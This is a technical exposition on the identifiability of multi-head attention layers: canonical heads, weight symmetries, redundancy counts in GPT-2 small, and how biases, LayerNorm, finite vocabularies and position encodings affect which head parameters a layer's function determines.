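The head independence theorem reduces comparing two layers on every possible input to a check on finitely many matrices. Let the first layer have heads $(A_1,B_1),\dots,(A_h,B_h)$ and the second $(A'_1,B'_1),\dots,(A'_{h'},B'_{h'})$, where $h$ and $h'$ may differ. Subtracting the second layer's output from the first's gives the output of a combined layer with $h+h'$ heads, in which the second layer's OV matrices $B'_j$ are replaced by $-B'_j$.

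The theorem applies only to heads with distinct QK matrices, and the combined layer may not have them. If the two layers do compute the same function, we should expect QK matrices to turn up at least twice, once on each side. So the first step is to merge all heads that share a QK matrix, adding their OV matrices. The merged heads have distinct QK matrices, so if their total is zero on every input, each merged OV matrix must be zero. That is, for every matrix $A$,

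$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=A}B_i=\sum_{j:\,A'_j=A}B'_j ,$$

where a sum with no terms counts as zero. Tran and colleagues state this as a corollary of the 2024 theorem. The converse needs no theorem, because if the sums agree for every $A$, the two layers' outputs agree term by term. Only matrices that occur in at least one of the layers need checking, which for two 12-head layers means at most 24.

A second corollary states the same condition in terms of the weights. It compares the products $W^QW^{K\top}$ without the factor $1/\sqrt{D_k}$, which is valid only when both layers have heads of the same size. For example, if a head of size 16 and a head of size 64 have the same product, their scores differ by a factor of two, so their QK matrices differ.

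### Reducing a layer to its canonical heads

The comparison is easier one layer at a time. Merging heads within each layer in the same way, and dropping any sums that are zero, leaves that layer's canonical heads. Two layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same canonical heads, in any order.

This example uses the heads $(A_1,B_1)$ and $(A_2,B_2)$ of the two-head toy layer, along with $(C,E)$, the head that gave the same output as head 1 on a single input. The table below lists the five heads of a layer, and its last two columns give what each head adds on the two-token input $(1,0),(0,1)$.

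| Head | QK matrix | OV matrix | Adds for token 1 | Adds for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A_1$ | $\tfrac14B_1$ | (0, 0.75) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | $C$ | $E$ | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | $A_2$ | $B_2$ | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | $A_1$ | $\tfrac34B_1$ | (0, 2.25) | (0, 1.5) |
| 5 | $C$ | $-E$ | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |
| Layer output | | | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |

Heads 1 and 4 share a QK matrix and merge into $(A_1,B_1)$. Heads 2 and 5 also share one, but their OV matrices sum to zero, so the merged head drops out. The canonical heads are $(A_1,B_1)$ and $(A_2,B_2)$, the same as in the toy layer, so the two layers agree on every input of every length. Heads 2 and 5 make the largest individual contributions in the table, yet replacing $C$ in both of them with any other matrix would not change the function the layer computes.

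The comparison must keep each OV matrix paired with its QK matrix. Swapping the OV matrices of the toy layer's heads gives $(A_1,B_2)$ and $(A_2,B_1)$. The new layer has the same QK and OV matrices as the original, and it agrees with the original on every one-token input, because the heads affect that output only through $B_1+B_2$. But on the two-token input it returns $(1,2)$ for token 1 and $(2,3)$ for token 2, which are the original outputs swapped.

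A canonical head can have too high a rank to be a single head of the original size. If two heads of size 64 share a QK matrix, the canonical head's OV matrix is the sum of their OV matrices, which each have rank at most 64. The sum can have rank as high as 128. If its rank is above 64, it must be divided between two heads, and there are many ways to do that.

The function also determines the number of canonical heads. If a layer has twelve heads with distinct QK matrices and nonzero OV matrices, no layer with eleven heads computes the same function, however large those heads are. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, reports the weaker result that no single head with a comparable number of effective parameters can replace several heads unless the whole model uses longer token vectors. If the token vectors stay the same length, the corollary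 rules out replacement by a single head of any size.

### When the weights themselves must match

What remains is how the four weight matrices of each head can differ between two layers that compute the same function. The main theorem of Tran and colleagues answers this for two layers with the same $h$, $D$, $D_k$ and $D_v$. It has four conditions:

- (a) Neither $D_k$ nor $D_v$ exceeds $D$.
- (b) All QK and OV matrices in both layers have full rank.
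- (c) The first layer's QK matrices are pairwise distinct.
- (d) The second layer's QK matrices are pairwise distinct.

Write the second layer's weights with a bar. Under these conditions, the two layers agree on every input of every length if and only if there are a reordering $\tau$ of the heads and, for each head, an invertible $D_k\times D_k$ matrix $M_i$ and an invertible $D_v\times D_v$ matrix $N_i$ such that

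$$\overline W^Q_{\tau(i)}=W^Q_iM_i,\quad \overline W^K_{\tau(i)}=W^K_i(M_i^{-1})^\top,\quad \overline W^V_{\tau(i)}=W^V_iN_i,\quad \overline W^O_{\tau(i)}=N_i^{-1}W^O_i .$$

"Full rank" has to mean rank $D_k$ for a QK matrix and rank $D_v$ for an OV matrix. Both are $D\times D$, but a QK matrix is built from two matrices with only $D_k$ columns each, so its rank can't exceed $D_k$. Likewise, an OV matrix's rank can't exceed $D_v$. Requiring rank $D$ would exclude every layer whose heads are smaller than the model's width, which rules out nearly every transformer in use.

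One direction of the theorem follows by substitution, since $M_i$ and $N_i$ cancel in the products. For the other direction, we apply the corollary to head $i$ of the first layer, with $A=A_i$. This shows that $B_i$ is the sum of the OV matrices of all heads in the second layer whose QK matrix is $A_i$. Since $B_i$ is not zero, there is at least one such head, and by (d) there is at most one. So head $i$ matches exactly one head in the second layer, which has the same QK and OV matrices. By (c), no two heads in the first layer match the same head in the second, so the matching is a reordering.

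The matrices $M_i$ and $N_i$ come from a standard fact about rank factorisation, which is the writing of a matrix of rank $r$ as a product of two matrices with inner dimension $r$. Suppose that a head and its partner satisfy

$$W^QW^{K\top}=\overline W^Q\,\overline W^{K\top},$$

and that the product has rank $D_k$. Every column of the product is a combination of the columns of $W^Q$. There are only $D_k$ of those, so they form a basis of the product's column space. The columns of $\overline W^Q$ form a basis of the same space, for the same reason. An invertible matrix converts one basis into the other, so $\overline W^Q=W^QM$ for some invertible $M$. Putting this into the equation gives

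$$W^Q\left(W^{K\top}-M\,\overline W^{K\top}\right)=0 .$$

The columns of $W^Q$ are linearly independent, so the bracket is zero and $\overline W^K=W^K(M^{-1})^\top$. Applying the same steps to $W^VW^O$ gives $N$. The basis conversion is unique, so there is only one possible $M$, and we can compute it by solving a linear system.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Suppose first that two heads share a QK matrix, as heads 1 and 4 of the five-head layer do. Their OV matrices are $\frac{1}{4}B_1$ and $\frac{3}{4}B_1$, and the layer would compute the same function if both were $\frac{1}{2}B_1$. But changing bases inside a head doesn't change its OV matrix, and reordering the heads only moves the OV matrices between them. So the layer's function no longer determines the weights up to the changes that the theorem lists.

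A zero OV matrix breaks the pairing step, since a head that writes nothing needs no partner. If a product falls short of full rank without being zero, the damage is smaller. Take a head with $D=D_k=2$ and

$$W^Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^K=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \overline W^Q=W^Q,\qquad \overline W^K=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both pairs have the same product, the QK matrix. However, $W^K$ has rank 1 and $\overline W^K$ has rank 2, and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a rank, so no $M$ takes one pair to the other. The second query column is zero, so the second key column can be anything without changing the product. This difference doesn't matter when comparing only the pairs $(A_i,B_i)$.

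Tran and colleagues describe all four conditions as necessary, but checking one of the two layers is enough. If the first layer has $h$ heads with distinct QK matrices and nonzero OV matrices, it has $h$ canonical heads. A second layer with $h$ heads and the same function must also have $h$ canonical heads, so none of its heads can be a duplicate or have a zero OV matrix. Condition (d) then holds automatically. Matched heads have the same QK and OV products, so if the first layer's products have full rank, the second's do too. Condition (a) also follows, because a $D\times D$ matrix can't have rank $D_k$ if $D_k$ is larger than $D$. This matters to someone who has only one model's weights and wants to know whether other weights, which they have never seen, could compute the same function with different heads.

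### The symmetry group

The changes that the theorem leaves are the familiar ones, basis changes inside each head and a reordering of the heads. Tran and colleagues write the group as

$$S_h\times GL(D_k)^h\times GL(D_v)^h .$$

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the same transformations but writes the group as a semidirect product, $\left(GL(D_k)^h\times GL(D_v)^h\right)\rtimes S_h$. This notation is more accurate because the order of rescaling and swapping heads matters, whereas in a direct product it would not. If we double the query matrix in slot 1, halve the key matrix there, and then swap the heads in slots 1 and 2, the rescaled head ends up in slot 2. If we swap first, the same rescaling applies to the other head.

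Tran and colleagues call this the "maximal symmetric group", which is too strong if taken literally. For example, the rule "if the first entry of head 1's query matrix is positive, double that matrix and halve the key matrix, and otherwise do nothing" never changes the layer's function and can be undone, so it is a symmetry, but no fixed $M$ describes it. The theorem does show that, wherever its conditions hold, the group connects any two sets of weights with the same function. That is enough for identifiability, and more than is usually known. In most networks, as Zhao and colleagues remark, the full group of symmetries is hard to characterise, and researchers work with known subgroups.

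Softmax adds no symmetry of its own to the bare attention layer. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues list this shift among the symmetries of a softmax that follows a linear map. But no change to a QK matrix in the bare layer shifts the scores this way. Replacing $A$ by $A+G$ changes the score of token $b$ for token $a$ by $x_aGx_b^\top$. For the shift to cancel, this number must be the same for every $x_b$. It is zero when $x_b$ is the zero vector, so it must be zero for all tokens, and then $G=0$.

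The group is also specific to the layer's own output. In the transformer block that Tran and colleagues study, a normalisation step and a small feed-forward network follow the attention layer. Reordering the coordinates of the attention output, which permutes the columns of every OV matrix in the same way, leaves the block's final output unchanged if the feed-forward network's input weights are reordered to match. This block has no residual connection, the usual link that adds a layer's input to its output and so ties their coordinates together. Tran and colleagues prove that the transformations they list are symmetries of the block, but not that there are no others.

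Positional encodings can shrink the group of weight changes that leave the layer's computation unchanged. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys before their dot product. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang) reports that this reduces the group acting on a head's query and key weights from $D_k^2$ dimensions to $D_k$.

### What the function determines about a head

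If a layer satisfies the conditions, its function determines the pairs $(A_i,B_i)$ up to their numbering, including which OV matrix belongs to which QK matrix. It therefore determines everything that can be calculated from a pair, including the head's attention weights on any input, the vectors the head adds to the output, and the ranks and singular values of both matrices.

It does not determine the query, key, value and output matrices separately, nor anything that depends on the coordinates inside a head. Suppose that a head of size 2 gives one token the query $(3,4)$ and another the key $(1,2)$. Their dot product is $3+8=11$. Now apply

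$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The query becomes $(3,7)$ and the key becomes $(-1,2)$, and their dot product is still $-3+14=11$. The query is now longer, and the first coordinate of the key has changed sign. A finding such as "the second query coordinate of this head responds to plural nouns" therefore depends on the choice of basis, as does a comparison of the lengths of two query vectors. A finding about the score that one token receives from another holds in every basis.

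Anyone who needs specific query and key matrices can choose them by convention. Morrow describes a convention that uses the singular value decomposition $W^QW^{K\top} = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Splitting $\Sigma$ evenly gives the query matrix $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and the key matrix $V\Sigma^{1/2}$. This still leaves some ambiguity, because one can reorder the columns or flip the sign of a column in both matrices at once. Morrow considers the convention impractical to enforce during training because each update would require new decompositions.

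Tran and colleagues build networks that process transformer weights. These networks receive the four matrices of each head as inputs, along with the products $W^QW^{K\top}$ and $W^VW^O$. Changing the basis inside a head does not affect these products, so the networks don't have to learn that two versions of a head that differ only in basis are the same.

### Counting the freedom

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the language models that OpenAI released under that name in 2019, has token vectors of length 768 and 12 heads of size 64 in each layer. Leaving biases aside, the query, key, value and output matrices of a layer hold $4\times768^2=2{,}359{,}296$ weights. Each head has $64^2$ independent directions of change in its query and key matrices that leave the function alone, and another $64^2$ in its value and output matrices. For 12 heads that makes

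$$12\times(64^2+64^2)=98{,}304 ,$$

or one twenty-fourth of the weights. The head order has $12!$ possibilities, about 479 million, but these are isolated points and add no directions.

In general, when $hD_k=hD_v=D$, the share is

$$\frac{h\,(D_k^2+D_v^2)}{4D^2}=\frac{1}{2h}.$$

The amount of freedom always equals the number of weights in one head's query and key matrices. The table varies the number of heads but keeps the width at 768, so the layer's total number of weights stays the same.

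| Heads | Head size | Directions without effect | Share of weights | Directions that change the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,179,648 | 1/2 | 1,179,648 |
| 6 | 128 | 196,608 | 1/12 | 2,162,688 |
| 12 | 64 | 98,304 | 1/24 | 2,260,992 |
| 24 | 32 | 49,152 | 1/48 | 2,310,144 |
| 768 | 1 | 1,536 | 1/1536 | 2,357,760 |

Morrow derived the share $1/(2h)$ in September 2026. (The paper gives the remaining share for six heads as "11/12 or about 83%", but 11/12 is about 92%.) The derivation identifies directions without effect, which shows only that there are at least this many. The head independence theorem shows that generic weights have no more. The count also requires heads to be no larger than the token vectors. In one of Morrow's examples, tokens have a single coordinate and a head has size 3, so the query and key matrices hold six numbers, of which only one combination matters.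 Five directions are free, but the formula $D_k^2$ would give nine, which is more than the number of weights.

The weight changes that leave the function the same follow curved paths, so a straight step along one of them preserves the function only to first order. For example, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix changes nothing, but adding 10% to the query matrix and subtracting 10% from the key matrix multiplies the scores by $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. The loss doesn't change to first order in such a direction, so plain gradient descent never steps along it. Optimisers that add momentum or rescale each weight separately can do so. In Morrow's small training runs, some updates did overlap with these directions, so part of each of those updates had no first-order effect on the model.

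Morrow uses the count to question the common explanation for using several attention heads, which is that separate heads can attend to different kinds of information. At a fixed number of weights, more heads also leave fewer weights redundant, so a model might improve for that reason alone. The table suggests that this can matter only when there are few heads. Going from one head to six nearly doubles the number of effective directions, whereas going from 12 to 24 adds about 2%. But smaller heads have QK matrices of lower rank, and Morrow points out that the layers with the least redundancy have the least expressive heads.

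The redundancy is small in a whole model, because much of a transformer lies outside its attention layers. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters, or about 1%. This agrees with the figure for one layer, since twelve layers like those of GPT-2 small have $12\times98{,}304=1{,}179{,}648$. Morrow contrasts such figures with experiments on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", in which researchers remove most of a network's weights and find that the rest, trained on their own, do about as well. Those experiments suggest that 10% to 20% of the weights matter, compared with roughly 90% or more by the count of symmetries. The two numbers measure different things, since a weight can be fully identifiable and still have so little effect that removing it makes no noticeable difference.

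Wang and Wang also tested the symmetries on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the models' outputs to machine precision, and transformations from outside it produced large errors. Wang and Wang take the large errors as evidence that the group is complete. This evidence is weak because tests can cover only some of the transformations outside the group, and an untested one might still preserve the function, so the claim of completeness depends on the proofs. The tests do confirm that the algebra holds in real models with many layers, where mishandling a detail of the architecture would have caused errors.

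### Does the redundancy affect what a model can learn?

The functional dimension, shown in the last column of the table, is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function. It equals the number of weights minus the number of independent directions that have no effect. Henry and colleagues calculated it in 2024 for stacks of attention layers without softmax. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* (ICML 2026) proved again that the only symmetries of generic weights are basis changes and reordering the heads, then gave a formula for the functional dimension of multi-head attention.

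The paper then tests whether the functional dimension predicts how many bits of data a trained model can memorise. The experiment varies the number of heads while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The bits memorised per parameter vary with the number of heads, so capacity does not depend only on the number of parameters. Dividing the bits by the functional dimension instead removes most of this variation.

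If memory were exactly proportional to functional dimension in a model made only of attention layers like those in the table, a single head would store 0.5 units per parameter, two heads 0.75, and 12 heads 0.96. Parameter counts would then be a poor guide to capacity when comparing one head with two, but a good one when comparing 12 with 24.

The result gives some support to Morrow's suspicion that part of the benefit of multiple heads comes from having fewer redundant weights. The comparison is confounded, however, because adding heads at a fixed number of parameters means shrinking something else, usually each head. A layer that memorises more random data also need not be better at predicting text. Still, the number of redundant directions is calculated without any data or training, yet subtracting it accounts for most of a difference measured in trained models.

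## Checking the conditions in a real layer: biases, normalised inputs and near-duplicate heads

A layer's function determines its canonical heads if the layer has no biases and its tokens can be any real vectors. GPT-2 meets neither condition, because its attention layers add a bias at each of the four projections and a normalisation step restricts the vectors that reach them. Both differences prevent us from recovering part of each head from the layer's outputs alone, but we can work out exactly which part.

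### Bias terms

Suppose a head adds a bias $b^Q$ to every query and a bias $b^K$ to every key. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{D_k}$, the score of token $x_b$ for token $x_a$ becomes

$$(x_aW^Q+b^Q)(x_bW^K+b^K)^\top=x_aW^QW^{K\top}x_b^\top+b^QW^{K\top}x_b^\top+(x_aW^Q+b^Q)\,b^{K\top}.$$

The last term does not involve $x_b$, so it adds the same number to all of $x_a$'s scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The key bias therefore has no effect. In Morrow's training runs, its gradient was zero up to rounding error.

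The query bias does matter, because it adds $w\,x_b^\top$ to the score, where $w=b^QW^{K\top}/\sqrt{D_k}$, so some tokens attract more attention no matter which token is attending. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, call this the content term and call the term that depends on both tokens the context term. They noticed that several standard implementations, including the original code of Google's language model BERT, use biases that the textbook formula leaves out.

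Value biases behave differently again. If head $i$ gives the tokens weights $p_1,\dots,p_L$, which sum to one, it contributes

$$\sum_j p_j\,(x_jW_i^V+b_i^V)\,W_i^O=\sum_j p_j\,x_jB_i+b_i^VW_i^O .$$

Each head adds a constant to every token, and the layer's output depends only on the sum of these constants and the output bias. For example, give head 1 of the toy layer a value bias of ¼, which adds $(0,1)$ to its output at every token, and set the output bias to $(0,-1)$. Head 1 now contributes $(0,4)$ and $(0,3)$ instead of $(0,3)$ and $(0,2)$, but the layer computes the same function.

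This trade requires an output bias. In GPT-2 small, the output blocks of the 12 heads together form a 768-by-768 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, changing only the value biases always changes the total, so in a model without output biases the function would also determine each head's constant.

The head independence theorem still holds with biases, after one adjustment. In the repeated-token proof, the difference between two scores becomes $s_i=(qA_i+w_i)u^\top$, and two heads now have the same difference for all $q$ and $u$ only if they have the same $A_i$ and $w_i$. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The function therefore determines the triples $(A_i,w_i,B_i)$ up to order, and also determines one total constant. Heads with equal QK matrices but different vectors $w_i$ are no longer duplicates, so query biases make heads slightly easier to tell apart.

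In their 2026 experiments, Tran and colleagues handle biases by attaching each one to its weight matrix as an extra row, which gives every token an extra coordinate equal to 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the enlarged matrices, because it requires arbitrary token vectors and these always end in 1. The function doesn't determine the key bias, which appears in the last column of the enlarged QK matrix.

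Morrow counts one redundant key bias and one redundant value bias per coordinate of the token vector when the heads' combined width equals the model's width. In GPT-2 small that makes 1,536 per layer, compared with 98,304 redundant directions from basis changes. A basis change must now transform the query and key biases along with their matrices. Morrow's claim that the key bias is irrelevant in any softmax head is too general. Rotary position encoding rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the key bias adds a different amount to each score and no longer cancels.

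### Tokens whose coordinates sum to zero

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to each token before attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates from each coordinate, rescales the result to length $\sqrt D$, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Tran and colleagues describe the first two steps as a projection perpendicular to the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$, followed by a rescaling. After these two steps, every token $x$ satisfies $x\mathbf 1^\top=0$.

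Now change a head's matrices to

$$A+\mathbf 1^\top g+k^\top\mathbf 1,\qquad B+\mathbf 1^\top e,$$

where $g$, $k$ and $e$ are any row vectors. The score of $x_b$ for $x_a$ changes by $(x_a\mathbf 1^\top)(gx_b^\top)+(x_ak^\top)(\mathbf 1x_b^\top)$, which is zero, and $xB$ changes by $(x\mathbf 1^\top)e$, which is also zero. So the head does exactly what it did before.

No other changes have this property. Suppose that adding $G$ to $A$ never affects the attention weights. Then $x_aGx_b^\top$ must be the same for every possible $x_b$. Since $-x_b$ is a possible token whenever $x_b$ is, this number equals its own negative and must be zero. A matrix $G$ that gives zero for all pairs of possible tokens has the form $\mathbf 1^\top g+k^\top\mathbf 1$. Let $P=I-\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf 1/D$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean. Then the function can determine at most $PA_iP$ and $PB_i$.

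The impostor that imitated head 1 of the toy layer is an example:

$$A_1'-A_1=\begin{bmatrix}-\ln3&0\\0&\ln3\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_1'-B_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both differences have the invisible form. On the tokens $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both heads give the first token weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and contribute $(0,3.2)$. They also agree on every longer sequence of tokens whose coordinates sum to zero. In the bare layer, the single token $(1,0)$ distinguished the heads, but LayerNorm never produces that token.

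Normalised tokens lie on a sphere, and we can use the polynomial proof to show that heads which differ in the visible part still can't cancel. That proof varies only the number of copies, so it works for any two tokens on the sphere that give the heads different scores. When the matrices $PA_iP$ are pairwise distinct and $D\ge3$, almost every pair of tokens does, so if the layer's output is zero on all normalised inputs, every $PB_i$ is zero. Heads whose QK matrices differ only in the invisible part count as duplicates and merge. The proofs that scale the change in one token by $t$ don't carry over directly, because $q+tu$ leaves the sphere as $t$ varies.

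LayerNorm lets us add the same number to every entry in a column of the query, key or value matrix without changing what the layer computes. For GPT-2 small this gives $3\times768=2{,}304$ more redundant directions per layer. These column shifts are neither basis changes nor head reorderings. Wang and Wang correctly report that the symmetries of attention persist through LayerNorm, but they present the group of basis changes and head reorderings as complete for models such as GPT-2. That group is too small for a model that applies LayerNorm before attention, because it leaves out the column shifts.

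The learned gain stretches the coordinates by different amounts, which tilts the hyperplane that contains the tokens, and the bias then shifts it (*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, 2024). One direction is still missing, but it is no longer that of $\mathbf 1$. This affects a step in the head-matching method of Tran and colleagues, who subtract from each row of a QK matrix its mean and justify this by softmax's invariance to shifts. The subtraction changes the score of $x_b$ by a multiple of its coordinate sum, $\mathbf 1x_b^\top$, so it is harmless only when all tokens have the same sum. In a bare layer, it removes part of what the head computes.

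Many newer models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which rescales tokens without subtracting the mean. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that the tokens then lie on a sphere in the full space before the gain is applied. This sphere spans the space, so no part of $A_i$ or $B_i$ is hidden unless a gain is exactly zero.

### From open sets to a fixed vocabulary

A bare layer's outputs on a tiny ball around one three-token input determine its canonical heads. For any fixed length, the output of softmax attention is an analytic function of the tokens, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Two analytic functions that agree on an open set, however small, agree everywhere. If two bare layers agree on the ball, they therefore agree on all three-token inputs, and so have the same canonical heads.

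ReLU networks don't have this property. For any finite set of inputs, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks that agree on all of them, using small bumps that are zero at every tested point. They also prove that almost any $2n+1$ inputs determine the function of an analytic network with $n$ parameters. For an attention layer the size of GPT-2 small's, without biases, that is about 4.7 million inputs. Using the structure of attention reduces this to $D(2h+1)+1=19{,}201$ inputs of at most 65 tokens, for almost all weights. Both results omit LayerNorm and assume that the inputs can be any real vectors.

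But a language model's vocabulary is fixed, and its token vectors may be unsuitable. Suppose the only token vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two layers have heads that all share the same OV matrix $B$. The first layer's heads have the toy layer's QK matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. The second layer's heads have $A_1+A_2$ and the zero matrix.

| Attending token | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_1+A_2$ | Zero matrix |
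|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | favours $(1,0)$ | plain average | favours $(1,0)$ | plain average |
| $(0,1)$ | plain average | favours $(1,0)$ | favours $(1,0)$ | plain average |

"Favours" means that each copy of $(1,0)$ gets three times the weight of each copy of $(0,1)$. For either attending token, each layer has one head that favours $(1,0)$ and one that takes a plain average, so the two layers give the same output on every sequence of any length. But their heads behave differently. In the first layer, each head favours $(1,0)$ for a different attending token, while in the second, one head always favours $(1,0)$ and the other never does. The layers' outputs can differ when a sequence includes a token outside the vocabulary. If $B$ is the identity matrix and the sequence is $(0,1),(1,1)$, the outputs at the last token are $(1.5,2)$ and $(1.4,2)$.

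With a large vocabulary it's much harder to swap parts of heads like this. Suppose that any $D$ of the token vectors are linearly independent, and that the differences between token vectors span the whole space, so that no change to a QK matrix merely shifts the scores by a constant. If there are more than $(2h-1)(D-1)$ token vectors, two layers with at most $h$ canonical heads each can give the same outputs on every sequence only if they have the same QK matrices. A head of the second layer can have the same scores as any given other head in its layer for at most $D-1$ attending tokens. For each remaining token, its scores must match those of some head of the first layer. It therefore matches a single head on at least $D$ tokens, which makes their QK matrices equal. For a bare layer of GPT-2 small's size the threshold is 17,641, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. This count ignores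 biases, LayerNorm and position vectors, and it assumes exact outputs on sequences of any length. Tests on a narrow set of texts may use far fewer distinct vectors, so agreement there is weaker evidence that two layers have the same heads.

### Causal masks

Models that generate text usually have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kim and Kim's proof applies unchanged to masked layers, because it uses only the last token's output, and that token still attends to the whole sequence. The outputs at earlier positions add no information, since each is the same as the last token's output would be if the sequence ended there.

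The determinant proof of Tran and colleagues needs a small change under a causal mask, because it uses the output at the first token, which would then attend only to itself. Moving that token to the end fixes this. It can then attend to all the other tokens, and without positional encodings their order doesn't affect its output.

Some models also let each token attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. This doesn't affect whether the heads can be identified if the window covers at least three tokens. With a window of two, the four heads that cancel on all two-token inputs would cancel on every sequence.

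### Cleaning up weights before analysis

Researchers often remove these ambiguities before they study a model's heads, by choosing one convenient version of the weights. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, can do this when it loads a model. Let $z$ be a normalised token before the gain and bias, let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of gains, and let $\beta$ be LayerNorm's bias. A query is then

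$$(z\Gamma+\beta)W^Q+b^Q=z\,(\Gamma W^Q)+(\beta W^Q+b^Q),$$

so the gain can become part of the query matrix and LayerNorm's bias part of the query bias. The same works for keys and values. The usual steps are:

| Step | New weights |
|---|---|
| Fold in the gain and bias | $W^Q\to\Gamma W^Q$ and $b^Q\to b^Q+\beta W^Q$, likewise for keys and values |
| Centre what the heads read | $\Gamma W^Q\to P\Gamma W^Q$, likewise for keys and values |
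| Fold in the value biases | $b^O\to b^O+\sum_i b_i^VW_i^O$ and $b_i^V\to0$ |
| Centre what the heads write | $W_i^O\to W_i^OP$ and $b^O\to b^OP$ |

Folding the gain into the weights makes $\mathbf 1$ the missing direction again, so the centring in the second step removes exactly the part of the weights that doesn't affect the layer's output. Centring would be a mistake in a model with RMSNorm, where there is no such part. One could also set all the key biases to zero.

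The first three steps don't change what the layer computes from its normalised input. The last step removes the mean from the layer's output. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged if every later part of the model reads that output through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. In that case, an observer can determine the part of each OV matrix that writes along $\mathbf 1$ from the layer's output, but not from the model's predictions alone.

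Cleaned weights are easier to compare across heads, but they partly reflect a convention. Every head has a value bias of zero because the library moves all the constants into the output bias. Folding in the value biases can therefore change a ranking of heads by output size without changing the model's behaviour.

### Heads that are nearly the same

Two heads in a trained model are unlikely to have exactly equal QK matrices. But if the matrices are close, the outputs say little about how to divide the work between the heads. Write $S_i$ and $S_j$ for the matrices of attention weights of two heads on an input $X$, and move a matrix $C$ from head $j$'s OV matrix to head $i$'s. The layer's output changes by exactly

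$$(S_i-S_j)\,XC .$$

This is zero for equal QK matrices and small whenever the two heads have nearly the same attention weights. For example, if there are only two tokens, and one head scores the first token higher than the second by $\ln3$ while the other head does so by $\ln3+0.01$, their weights on the first token are 0.7500 and 0.7519. Moving $C$ then changes the output by less than 0.2% of the difference between what $C$ writes for the two tokens. Kim and Kim give a two-head construction showing that if the heads are only required to be distinct, there is no uniform limit on how much recovering the weights can magnify errors in the outputs.

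Once the gains are folded into the QK matrices, normalised tokens have length $\sqrt D$, so two heads' scores can differ by at most $D$ times the largest singular value of $A_i-A_j$. With $D=768$, that singular value must be below about 0.000013 to guarantee that no score differs by more than 0.01. This is a worst case, and the differences on real text may always be much smaller. Two heads with very different QK matrices can also have nearly the same attention weights on ordinary text, for instance if both put almost all their weight on the first token. Comparing weight matrices and comparing attention weights on data are therefore separate tests, and a pair of heads can count as near-duplicates under only one of them.

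Cordonnier and colleagues measured how much the heads have in common in BERT-base, which has 12 heads of size 64 in each layer. They compared the products $W^QW^{K\top}$, which stay the same when a head's queries and keys rotate together. (They also say that the original and rotated query matrices can have orthogonal column spaces, but this is wrong because the rotation leaves the column space unchanged.) The products for single heads were not low rank on average. But when they concatenated the query matrices of all the heads in a layer, did the same with the key matrices, and multiplied the two, about a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). They concluded that the heads focus on the same subspaces.

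This is weaker evidence of near-duplicates than it may sound, because multiplying the joined matrices adds up the heads' products, and a sum can have low rank even when the heads are nothing alike. In the toy layer, $A_1+A_2$ has rank 1, although $A_1$ and $A_2$ have no nonzero entry in common. Some of the concentration also comes from the multiplication itself. In the product of two independent random 768-by-768 matrices, the top third of the singular values holds about 87% of the energy.

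A second result in the same paper supports the idea of shared subspaces more directly. Cordonnier and colleagues designed a layer in which all heads use one query matrix and one key matrix, and each head has only its own vector $m_i$ of weights for the shared dimensions. They report that this makes the query and key projections four times smaller at the same accuracy. A head's QK matrix in this layer is proportional to

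$$\widetilde W^Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m_i)\,\widetilde W^{K\top}.$$

If the shared matrices have full column rank, two heads have the same QK matrix only when their vectors $m_i$ are equal. Heads can therefore use the same token features and still be identifiable, as long as they weight those features differently.

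## How rotary positions, shared keys and the absence of softmax change the answer

The head independence theorem covers a layer that ignores the order of its tokens, gives every head its own four weight matrices and uses softmax to turn scores into attention weights. Most large language models now encode order by rotating queries and keys, many let several heads share keys and values, and some layers don't use softmax. Each of these designs changes which heads count as duplicates, which symmetries remain, or both.

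### Adding position vectors

The original transformer and GPT-2 encode order by adding a vector $p_n$ to the token at position $n$ before the first layer. These vectors consist of sines and cosines in the original transformer and are learned in GPT-2. If $P$ is the matrix of position vectors, an attention layer that receives these tokens computes $F(X+P)$ instead of $F(X)$. Tran and colleagues point out that this only shifts the input. Since $X+P$ runs through all inputs of a given length when $X$ does, two layers with the same position vectors agree on every input exactly when they would agree without them. The canonical heads and the symmetry group therefore do not change.

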